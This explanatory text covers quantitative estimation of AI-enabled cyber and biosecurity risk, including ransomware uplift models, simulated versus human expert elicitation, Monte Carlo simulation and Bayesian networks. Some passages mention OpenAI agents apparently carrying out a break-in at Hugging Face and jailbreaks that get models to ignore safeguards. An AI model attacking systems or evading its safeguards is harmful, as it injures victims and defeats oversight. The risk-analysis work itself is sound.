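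Records from before an AI system existed aren't enough to estimate the risk without it, because that risk also changes over time. Ransomware payments fell by about 36% in 2024, to $813 million, according to figures Murray and colleagues cite from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. AI models improved a great deal that year, but police also disrupted LockBit, then the leading ransomware operation, and victims were becoming less willing to pay. Payments might have fallen further without AI, or AI might have made no difference.

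The study's baseline comes mostly from figures for the previous two or three years, because the researchers believe few attackers were using AI effectively then. They define the baseline as a world where any AI that attackers have can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. The period doesn't quite fit that definition, since they also report that GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of their two benchmarks. Some of the ransomware figures are from 2025, when models were even better.

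If the records already include some losses due to AI, an estimator can count these twice. Suppose that recorded losses are $100 million, of which AI caused $20 million, and that more capable AI will eventually triple the $80 million baseline to $240 million. An estimator who triples the recorded figure will predict $300 million.

### The model of ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues publish one of their nine models in full. In it, a criminal group of about ten people, with around $1 million in resources, attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, and steals and encrypts the firm's data.

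To estimate the number of such groups, the researchers start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from a larger operation. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups target firms of this size. They then assume that 40% of the groups that target such firms both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both break in through software flaws. This gives about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a range from one to 40.

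The researchers estimated how many attacks each group attempts in a year in three ways. Staff time gave an estimate of 150, working backward from known successes gave 350, and assuming that a group needs a ransom a month to keep its members motivated gave 400. They chose 200, giving the most weight to the estimate from staff time. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the finished model's success rate is only 6.4%. At that rate, the same reasoning would give roughly 550 and 625 attempts.

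The 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at nine steps, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving to other machines. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year and each successful attack costs $815,000, the baseline is about $104 million a year. The study rounds the cost per attack down and reports $102 million.

To estimate the uplift, the researchers link each uncertain factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 hacking exercises and measures the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had found and reported for rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank 47 of its tasks and asked one cybersecurity expert to check part of the ranking. An estimator reads a description of one task, assumes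 that the attackers' AI can solve it and every easier task, and judges what each factor would be in that case. The estimator then repeats this for harder tasks.

The table shows the most likely values that language models gave when acting as the estimators. "Current" means the best AI of October 2025, and "saturated" means AI that can solve the hardest task the researchers selected from each benchmark.

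| Factor | Benchmark | Baseline | Current | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Gets into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Runs malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gains administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moves to other machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
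| Encrypts files and disables recovery | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | Cybench | $550,000 | $630,000 | $630,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $700,000 | $760,000 |

The other four steps already had a baseline of at least 85%, so the researchers didn't ask for estimates of how AI would change them. If those steps are held constant and the probabilities are multiplied as before, the chance that an attack succeeds rises from 6.4% to about 10% with current AI and 13% with saturated AI. The expected annual loss rises from $104 million to about $250 million with current AI and $560 million with saturated AI, or 2.4 and 5.3 times the baseline. The higher chance of success contributes most to the increase in both cases, although the number of groups contributes almost as much in the saturated case.

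These multiples are only a rough guide, because a product of most likely values is not an average. The study uses simulation to combine the full ranges of values, and its most likely totals are $103 million with current AI and $196 million with saturated AI. The small gap between the $103 million total and the $102 million baseline does not measure what current AI adds, because the total is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the baseline is a simple multiplication. The two would differ even if AI had no effect.

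The estimated rise in attempts may be too small. The baseline of 200 attempts depends largely on staff time, because each attempt takes an average of 4.25 days of work. AI that could do most of that work would remove the limit. Yet the language models' estimate was only a 25% increase, even in the saturated case. The rationale was that more attempts would attract more attention and that people would still have to check the AI's output. This is reasonable for AI that advises a human hacker, but the estimate seems much too low for AI that can carry out attacks itself, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

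### Human experts and simulated ones

The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts for estimates on the small-firm model, and nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then discussed them with the others online and revised them in a second round. The process takes weeks or months, so the researchers used it for only one of the nine models.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Some argued that AI would bring in new groups by removing the need for technical skill. Others replied that the main barrier is being accepted by an established operation. LockBit, for example, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at persuading victims to pay. Not all the estimates were careful. One expert gave a figure that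 was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

Murray and colleagues also got estimates for all nine models, including this one, from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it answer as five invented experts, among them a network defence specialist and a malware analyst. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

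On the small-firm model, where both sets of estimates exist, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The change from the baseline matters more, and close probabilities are weaker evidence of agreement on that, because everyone started from the same baseline and many of the probabilities had little room to rise. For example, the language models raised the chance of moving to other machines only from 65% to 70%. A 6% error in the 70% figure is about four percentage points, nearly as large as the uplift for that step.

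For quantities, the language models' estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is lower by a factor of 11. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language models'. The language models gave lower estimates even though their version used a harder Cybench task to represent current AI. The fastest human team had taken 43 minutes to solve that task, compared with 11 minutes for the one in the human experts' version.

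Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth. The human average was high partly because of a few very large estimates, which may be wrong. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they had been told that the AI could solve both. Their answers also varied less than the human ones, which may only be because one model generated the answers of all five experts. The researchers had told the defence specialist to be conservative about attackers' abilities, which could have lowered the simulated estimates.

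### Results for all nine scenarios

According to the simulated experts, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Saturated AI raised the totals further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the uplift in every scenario.

Amateur phishing showed the largest uplift from current AI. The simulated experts attributed this to models' ability to write convincing personal emails and gather information about the targets. Neither benchmark tests these skills, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate therefore seems to rest mainly on what Claude learned about phishing in training, and a higher score on either benchmark would be weak evidence of how the risk has changed.

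The study also looked for signs that AI lets attackers take on larger victims. It found none for ransomware, where the number of groups attacking large firms barely rose. In the infrastructure scenarios, saturated AI brought more attackers to large facilities than to small ones, but successful attacks rose less at large facilities. This is at best weak evidence that attackers would change their targets.

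The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This could lower the risk for a while, but attackers who noticed would presumably stop using the tools, and the risk would return to its baseline. The study leaves out any response by defenders, so better defences can't explain the fall.

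Murray and colleagues suggest that part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. They often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline had, and this can lower an average even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study calculates the mean from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

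$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose that the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10, with a range of 1 to 100. The mean is 23.5. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the most likely number to 12 and gives a range of 6 to 20. The mean is now 12.3, so the estimated risk nearly halves even though the most likely number of attackers rose. The same problem affected individual factors in several of the other scenarios, including data breaches and denial of service, so the estimated uplift may be too low in some of the seven scenarios. Asking directly for the ratio between the risk with AI and the risk without it would avoid much of the problem.

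Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help compare risks, for example to decide which deserve attention first. Such a ranking is reliable only if the errors are similar across scenarios, and the small-firm model suggests they aren't. If language models underestimate quantities but not probabilities, they will rank a scenario too low when AI mainly increases the number of attacks, and too high when it mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed. A second human panel, on a scenario where AI mainly increases the number of attacks, would show how serious this problem is.

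### From a benchmark score to an attacker's chances

All of these estimates assume that experts can infer an attacker's chances from the tasks that a model solves. A smaller study from March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, gives some idea of how far experts agree. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about a single step of an attack, in which a cybercrime group that has got into a large American company through targeted phishing tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

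The experts considered five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty, assuming each time that the task was the hardest one the group's AI could solve. The easiest had taken the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. Seven of the 20 people invited answered every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The estimates were 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the pathway changed, the risk would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times in the second.

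Most of the spread in the second case came from disagreement between the two groups the organisers had split the experts into. For a model that could solve the fourth task, which had taken people about four hours, one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while everyone in the other group gave 33%. The first group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group considered the exercises too tidy, because real malware has to cope with many connected problems at once. It also argued that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model.

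Some of this gap may have come from the discussions. The organisers had split the experts by employer, not by opinion. On the fourth task, one member of the more worried group first estimated 40%, which was closer to the other group's first estimates (32% and 35%) than to those of their own colleagues (55% and 60%). After talking to those colleagues, they moved to 55%. Several participants also felt pushed to raise their answer each time because the tasks got harder. The experts in the December study may have felt the same pressure, since they saw all their task descriptions together.

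Both groups assumed that the model could solve the task but disagreed about how much that ability would help a criminal, so better scores on the same kind of exercise wouldn't settle the question. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the steps of an attack more directly, for example by comparing how well people do with and without AI. The December study still relies on Cybench, so its estimates depend on the same unresolved question.

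### Whether AI has reached the "saturated" setting

The "current" column was partly out of date even when the study appeared. Its Cybench figure comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its BountyBench figure comes from o3, an older OpenAI model, because nobody had updated the public leaderboard. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that the best AI has since moved well beyond the level in this column. The "saturated" column is probably now the better guide to the best AI, but the break-in wasn't a benchmark test, so it can't confirm that AI has reached that level.

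Even a very high score might not count as saturation because of how Murray and colleagues convert scores into ability levels. On BountyBench, they add up the difficulty ranks of the tasks a model solved. The o3 model solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treat the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Those 14 include twelve tasks the model failed and leave out three harder ones it solved.

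The hardest task on the list is number 47, and the ranks from 1 to 47 add up to 1,128. A model can reach that total only by solving every task. If it failed only the easiest one, it would score 1,127, which is below saturation as the study defines it.

On Cybench, the saturated setting requires a model to reach task 38 of 42 (the public collection has two more tasks than the original paper). Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 37 tasks, and the researchers counted the other five as failures. If they treated a newer model the same way, a perfect score on those 37 tasks would still leave it one task short. Determining whether AI has reached the saturated setting therefore requires results for individual tasks, not just an overall percentage.

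The opposite problem arises once a model can do the hardest selected tasks. The study has no estimates beyond that level, so every later model gets the same estimated uplift, however much better it is. Distinguishing between these models would require choosing harder tasks and asking the experts again.

### What observed losses could show

Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that there is little data linking AI to actual harm, but that numerical estimates at least make errors easier to find. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and the yearly figures for actual harm don't change, its builders have a clear reason to review it.

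Such a check would hardly work for the small-firm model alone. At the baseline, its ten groups collect about $21 million a year in ransoms, less than 3% of the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. With the saturated values in the table, they would collect about $109 million, which would raise the worldwide total by about 11%, much less than it fell in 2024. Detecting the change would require separate records for this size of firm and this kind of break-in.

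If AI had the same effect on all ransomware, worldwide payments would rise about fivefold, to more than $4 billion a year, an obvious increase. If payments instead stayed near $800 million for several years after attackers gained access to such AI, the experts may have overestimated how much it helps attackers. Or they may have been right, but safeguards kept most criminals from using it or firms improved their defences. The study assumes unrestricted access and unchanged defences, so steady payments would show that its totals are poor forecasts, but not which estimate was wrong.

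The pattern of losses could be more informative than the total. In the saturated column, the chance of getting into a network rises from 60% to 77%, while the share of victims who pay stays at 30%. If AI caused an increase in ransomware, a larger share of attempted break-ins should succeed, but victims should be no more likely to pay. If the increase came only from weaker policing, there might be more attempts with the same success rate. Investigators would need records of both successful and failed attacks to tell these apart, and records of failed attacks are rarely public.

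## Combining the estimates and stating their uncertainty

The bank's analysts got their total of $640,000 a year by multiplying single values, but they don't know any of those values exactly. They may think 40 attempts a year to extract records is most likely but still consider 20 or 100 possible. The table gives an invented range for each of their nine inputs.

| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
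|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: attempts per year | 20 | 40 | 100 | 46.7 |
| Disclosure: chance of completion | 0.5% | 2% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Disclosure: cost | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1.4 million | $600,000 |
| Wrong advice: conversations per year | 80,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | 107,000 |
| Wrong advice: chance of a loss | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.023% |
| Wrong advice: cost | $1,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,333 |
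| Fraudulent payment: attempts per year | 2 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Fraudulent payment: chance of completion | 0.25% | 1% | 3.25% | 1.25% |
| Fraudulent payment: cost | $1 million | $4 million | $13 million | $5 million |

Combining all the lowest values gives $33,000 a year, and combining all the highest gives $15.4 million. That range is too wide to be useful, and its ends are very unlikely because all nine inputs would have to be extreme at once. The analysts need to know how likely the totals in between are.

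### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation answers this by trying out many combinations of values at random. It has five steps:

1. Get a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each input.
2. Fit a probability distribution to each set of three values.
3. Draw one random value from each distribution.
4. Multiply the values within each pathway and add up the pathways.
5. Repeat the draw thousands of times and keep all the totals.

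Murray and colleagues also ask each expert for a fourth number, the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest values. If an expert says 80%, about 80% of the area under the fitted curve lies between those two values. For probabilities, they use a beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$, with its peak at $m$. Its mean is $(a + 4m + b)/6$, the formula from the previous section. The bank's analysts can simplify this by using PERT for every input and treating the lowest and highest values as absolute limits.

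One draw might produce 55 disclosure attempts, a 1.5% chance of completion and a cost of $700,000, which multiply to $577,500. If the same draw gives $55,000 for wrong advice and $240,000 for fraudulent payments, the total is $872,500. Over many such draws, with all nine inputs independent, the totals have a mean of about $1.13 million and a median just over $1 million. About 83% of the totals are above $640,000 and about 7% are above $2 million.

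The assistant's expected loss is within the board's limit of $1 million a year when each input is set to its most likely value, but exceeds the limit when averaged over the uncertainty in the inputs. This is because the ranges extend further above the most likely values than below them. The number of attempts could be as much as 60 above its most likely value but only 20 below it, so its mean is 17% above its most likely value. For disclosures, the mean chance of completion is 25% higher than the most likely one and the mean cost is 20% higher. Multiplying these three increases raises the expected loss from disclosures by 75%, from $400,000 to $700,000.

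When the inputs are independent, the analysts can multiply their means to get the mean of the total without simulation. They need simulation to estimate the median or the chance of exceeding a limit, and to handle inputs that depend on each other. With 10,000 draws, random error in the bank's mean would typically be about $5,500. More draws would reduce that error, but not the error from a badly chosen input range.

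### Bad luck and ignorance

Each total in the simulation is a possible value of the bank's average annual loss, so the 7% is the chance that this average exceeds $2 million. The spread of the totals reflects the analysts' uncertainty about that average. Actual losses would vary from year to year even if the analysts knew the average perfectly, so the 7% is not the chance that the bank loses more than $2 million next year.

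Over a single year the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the bank suffers 0.05 fraudulent payments a year on average. The chance of at least one next year is then 4.9%. If the analysts instead think the true rate is either 0.01 or 0.09, with equal probability, the chance is 4.8%, almost the same. The difference is much larger for an insurer that covers 1,000 such banks. If it knows the rate is 0.05, it can expect about 50 frauds a year, and usually between 36 and 64. If all the banks share the same unknown rate, it should expect either about 10 or about 90. Covering more banks averages out chance variation, but it doesn't reduce the insurer's uncertainty about the rate.

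The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. The bank can hold reserves against an unlucky year, and it can reduce its ignorance by testing the assistant or collecting better records.

Murray and colleagues report only the uncertainty about average annual harm, and they acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. To calculate this loss-exceedance probability for a single year, the analyst adds two steps to each draw. After drawing the rate of completed events, the simulation draws a random number of events for the year at that rate, and then a separate loss for each event. These losses need their own distribution, with a heavy tail where the evidence suggests one. With the bank's ranges, the chance of at least one fraudulent payment in a year is about 7%, compared with 5% when the analysts used single values. If every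 such fraud costs at least $1 million, the chance of losing at least that much to fraud in a year is also about 7%.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

If several experts give estimates, the simulation has to keep each expert's estimates together when combining them. Suppose one expert expects 10 skilled attempts a year, each with a 50% chance of success, and another expects 100 clumsy attempts, each with a 5% chance. Both predict five successes a year. A simulation that picks the number of attempts and the chance of success independently would sometimes combine 100 attempts with a 50% chance, and sometimes 10 attempts with a 5% chance. It would average about 15 successes a year, three times what either expert predicts.

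Murray and colleagues avoid this by choosing one expert at random for each draw and taking every input from that expert. This also preserves differences in how pessimistic the experts are overall. If one gives high values for everything and another gives low values, mixing their answers would hide how far apart their totals are. Even when each expert is equally likely to be chosen, one very high estimate can dominate the mean, so it's useful to publish each expert's total alongside the average.

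For the same reason, analysts can't get a meaningful total by averaging the experts' most likely values and multiplying the results. Murray and colleagues ask experts for most likely values because these are easier to give than means, but use them only to fit the distributions.

### When factors rise together

Consider two equally likely worlds. In one, attackers succeed once a year and each success costs $1 million. In the other, they succeed nine times a year at $9 million each. The average number of successes is five and the average cost is $5 million, so multiplying the averages gives $25 million a year. But the annual loss is $1 million in one world and $81 million in the other, and the true mean is $41 million. The missing $16 million is the covariance of the two factors, which measures how strongly they vary together:

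$$E[XY] = E[X] \times E[Y] + \text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Dependence can also make the product of averages too high. If the frequent successes cost $1 million each and the rare one costs $9 million, the loss is $9 million in both worlds, but the product of the averages is $25 million, nearly three times as much.

Frequency and impact may well rise together as AI improves, because a model that helps more criminals attack may also help each of them steal more. In their review of open problems, Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models still assume that their inputs are independent, usually without justification.

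Whole pathways can also worsen together. Suppose each of three pathways has a 10% chance of costing $2 million a year and otherwise costs $100,000. The expected total is $870,000 whether or not the pathways are related, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. Adding up expected losses therefore misses a difference in the chance of losing more than $4 million, which is 2.8% if the pathways are independent and 10% if a single weakness in the AI model determines the outcome of all three.

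Estimating the relationship between each pair of inputs separately soon becomes impractical. Jackson and colleagues point out that five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The bank's nine inputs form 36. Estimates of how strongly each pair is related may also be so uncertain that including them doesn't improve the result. One solution is to link many inputs to a shared cause, as the model by Murray and colleagues does with benchmark scores. This covers only the dependence that the benchmarks capture. If criminals turn out to be better at using AI than an expert assumed, several inputs could be too low for the same reason, whatever the benchmark score.

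An analyst can also run the simulation for two extreme cases. The table compares the bank's original result with the result when all nine inputs move together, so that if one is near the bottom of its range, the others are too.

| | Independent inputs | Inputs that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1.13 million | $1.63 million |
| Median | About $1 million | About $1 million |
| Chance of exceeding $2 million | 7% | 28% |

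The middle of the distribution hardly changes, but a very bad result becomes four times as likely. The correct figures are probably between the two columns, unless some inputs tend to offset each other.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the total changes when one input changes. The bank's analysts could hold eight inputs at their means and move the ninth from the bottom of its range to the top. Moving the chance that a disclosure attempt succeeds raises the total from $570,000 to $2.25 million. Moving the chance that a piece of advice causes a loss raises it only from $1.10 million to $1.20 million. More testing of the assistant's defences against disclosure would therefore reduce the board's uncertainty about the total much more than a better study of its advice would.

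This method can mislead when inputs interact or when one range is much too narrow. If an overconfident expert puts an input between 1.9% and 2.1%, that input will seem not to matter. Murray and colleagues use Borgonovo's delta, a broader measure of how much the whole distribution of the total shifts once one factor is known. They found that the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Learning any one of them exactly would still leave most of the uncertainty.

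Attribution, by contrast, divides a change that the model predicts among its causes. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, raising the annual loss from $100 million to $600 million. If the analyst changes the number of attacks first, that change adds $100 million and the higher chance of success then adds $400 million. In the opposite order, the chance of success adds $200 million and the number of attacks adds $300 million. Shapley attribution averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives $200 million to the number of attacks and $300 million to the chance of success.

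Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the risk. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters and each factor's contribution depends only on how much that factor grew. In the example, doubling accounts for 39% of the increase ($\ln 2 / \ln 6$) and tripling for 61%.

In this analysis, no factor dominated across the nine scenarios. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could be negligible in another, or even lower the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. One reason the simulated experts gave was that attackers lack the infrastructure for many more attempts. Among the steps of an attack, getting into the network, running malicious code and causing the final damage (such as encrypting files) generally contributed most.

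The finding is a reason not to look for one defence that would cancel AI's effect on all cybercrime, but it is weaker evidence about any particular scenario. The attributions use the mean of each factor, which the simulated experts' narrow ranges sometimes lowered. The shares also don't show the size of the change, since a factor can account for 80% of a very small increase.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using both kinds of analysis to check a model's quality when there are no outcomes to compare it with. If the total hardly changes with an input, an error in that input matters less. If the ranking of the factors stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, the model is stable, though it could still be consistently wrong.

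### Order-of-magnitude bands

For many AI risks, assessors may not know enough to give even a range with a most likely value. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that without historical data or technical guarantees, assessors should place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than seek precise probabilities. They supply reference tables with concrete examples of each level so that different assessors use the bands consistently. Assessors also record their uncertainty at each step, so readers can trace how one doubtful assumption affects later ones.

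They compare the bands to probability bounds analysis, which calculates with upper and lower limits. If the frequency of completed events is between 0.01 and 0.1 a year and each costs between $1 million and $10 million, the expected annual loss must be between $10,000 and $1 million. These limits hold however the two quantities are related, so the analyst doesn't have to assume they are independent. The disadvantage is that multiplying two bands that each span a factor of 10 produces a result that spans a factor of 100.

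The bank's original table shows how much detail this can lose:

| Pathway | Completed events per year | Cost of each | Annual loss from the bands | Annual loss from single values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed records | 0.1 to 1 | $100,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $1 million | $400,000 |
| Wrong advice | 10 to 100 | $1,000 to $10,000 | $10,000 to $1 million | $40,000 |
| Fraudulent payment | 0.01 to 0.1 | $1 million to $10 million | $10,000 to $1 million | $200,000 |

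All three pathways get the same result, even though the single values differ by a factor of ten. A safeguard that halved the risk of disclosure might not change any band, while a tiny revision to an estimate could move a risk from the top of one band to the bottom of the next. Bands are better suited to sorting a long list of hazards, some of them perhaps a thousand times worse than others, than to choosing between two safeguards for the same assistant.

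### A Bayesian network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) instead models how the causes of a risk influence each other. It sketches a Bayesian network for AI-assisted phishing, in which each node is a variable with a few possible states. Some nodes describe the attack, such as the AI's command of language and how credible the message is, and others describe the defence, such as email filtering and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email.

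A smaller network with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the attacker's AI writes very well. If it does, its message is credible with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.3. The message is therefore credible 60% of the time. An employee who receives a credible message opens it half the time, and an employee who receives an unconvincing one opens it a tenth of the time. The filter lets through 20% of all messages. The probability that an employee opens the message is

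$$0.2 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1) = 0.068$$

If a test then shows that the AI writes very well, the probability rises to 0.084. Analysts can also use the network to infer the causes of an event. If an employee has opened a malicious message and nobody has tested the AI, the chance that it writes very well rises from 60% to 74%. A simulation that only runs forward doesn't provide this update directly.

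The probabilities could come from tests of AI models, reports on criminals' methods, historical records, studies of employees and expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Fred Heiding and others in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in AI-written phishing emails. The rate was about the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for conventional phishing emails. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms.

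If a filter missed 2.75% of the messages and people clicked on 54% of those, about 1.5% of all attempts would succeed. This estimate assumes that the 54% click rate holds for messages that get past the filter, but those messages may also be unusually good at fooling people. The network therefore needs an arrow between those two nodes and data on messages that got past the filter. The experiment also counted clicks, while the final node is about opening an email. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities a network needs.

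They present their network as an illustration rather than a working estimate, and it doesn't calculate an annual loss. For that, an analyst would also need the number of messages, what happens after an employee opens one, and the resulting damage. The probability tables can become very large. A node with four causes, each with four possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 256 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

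Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because, they write, simulation typically requires established historical data. This contrast seems overstated, because simulation is one way to calculate a Bayesian network's result. Murray and colleagues use it this way, and take many of their network's values from experts. Both methods need the same evidence and are less reliable when it is missing.

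### When more detail stops helping

Splitting a quantity into parts helps only if people can estimate the parts better than the whole. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of an attack's chance of success is typically wrong by a factor of two. The analyst instead multiplies estimates for four steps, each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25, slightly worse than the direct estimate. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of about five. With independent errors, using four steps is an improvement only if each estimate is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 1.4.

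Murray and colleagues limit such splitting with rules. They break a step into specific techniques only where AI would help with some of them more than others, and they include only the essential techniques. They leave a step whole if attackers nearly always succeed at it or if nobody knows how they would do it. They also chose not to model one typical computer network in detail, because data on any particular network are scarce and experts would have had to supply too many estimates.

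Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, and participants doubted that today's data justify much more complex models. A detailed model can look precise even when its result depends heavily on guesses. Participants instead favoured using several simpler models with different assumptions. Two such models may give very different estimates of the annual damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, which is enough for some decisions.

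In both of the bank's simulations, disclosures cost more than fraudulent payments, whether the inputs are independent ($700,000 against $375,000) or move together ($990,000 against $570,000). The analysts can therefore recommend halving disclosures before halving fraudulent payments without knowing how the inputs are related. They would need to know this to decide how much money the bank should hold against a very bad outcome.

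## Holistic expert judgement of AI risk

The bank's simulation needs 27 numbers, three for each of its nine inputs. A fraud manager who tells the board that the assistant will cost "about $1 million a year" gives only one. Experts on AI risk also often give a single overall estimate, partly because there is so little data on the individual parts of the risk.

The most direct way to estimate a risk is to ask experts for one probability of the whole outcome. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the population by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 1.5% and domain experts at 8%. We can't tell from these two numbers whether the groups disagree about how many people would try to cause such an outbreak, how many would succeed, or how far the disease would spread.

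An expert can also give a probability that applies only if some event happens, such as AI passing a particular test. Other experts rate a risk on a scale with defined levels or describe it with a word such as "low".

### Delphi and IDEA

Organisers usually ask several experts, because some of their errors cancel out. In an ordinary meeting, senior or talkative people can sway the rest, so researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, the organisers report a statistic such as the median.

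The IDEA protocol takes its name from its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the question and give private estimates, typically a lowest, a highest and a best value. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them, mainly to find out whether they understood the question the same way and what evidence each has. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts talk to each other directly, unlike in a classic Delphi study, but neither method requires them to agree.

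Both methods can also supply the inputs to a decomposition, since a panel's judgement is holistic only if the organisers ask about the whole risk. SaferAI's cybersecurity experts made, discussed and revised their estimates in a similar way, but they estimated the number of attackers and the chance of success at each step of an attack.

The rule for combining experts' estimates can matter as much as their discussion. If three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 1.8%. Calculating an expected loss requires the mean, because the median would stay at 0.3% even if the third expert said 50%.

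### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

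The organisers then asked for the same probability under 13 hypothetical levels of AI capability. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of how well someone can fix experiments that have gone wrong. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the institute describes the generalists' results as similar.

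The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed, because it shrinks as more people take part, even if their opinions stay as far apart. In a later survey by the institute on nearly the same outcome, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

The experts thought that safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of deterring people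 from trying from the effect of making attempts fail. Righetti had to specify such details to get his increase from 0.15% to 1.05%. His estimate, however, covers only epidemics that lone attackers start deliberately, and has a lower threshold of 10,000 deaths.

### Checking the conditional forecasts

Although these forecasts have no parts to inspect, readers can check them for consistency. A forecaster's overall probability must be an average of the probabilities with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the virology test can't think AI has more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The survey's medians are consistent with this limit, since most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

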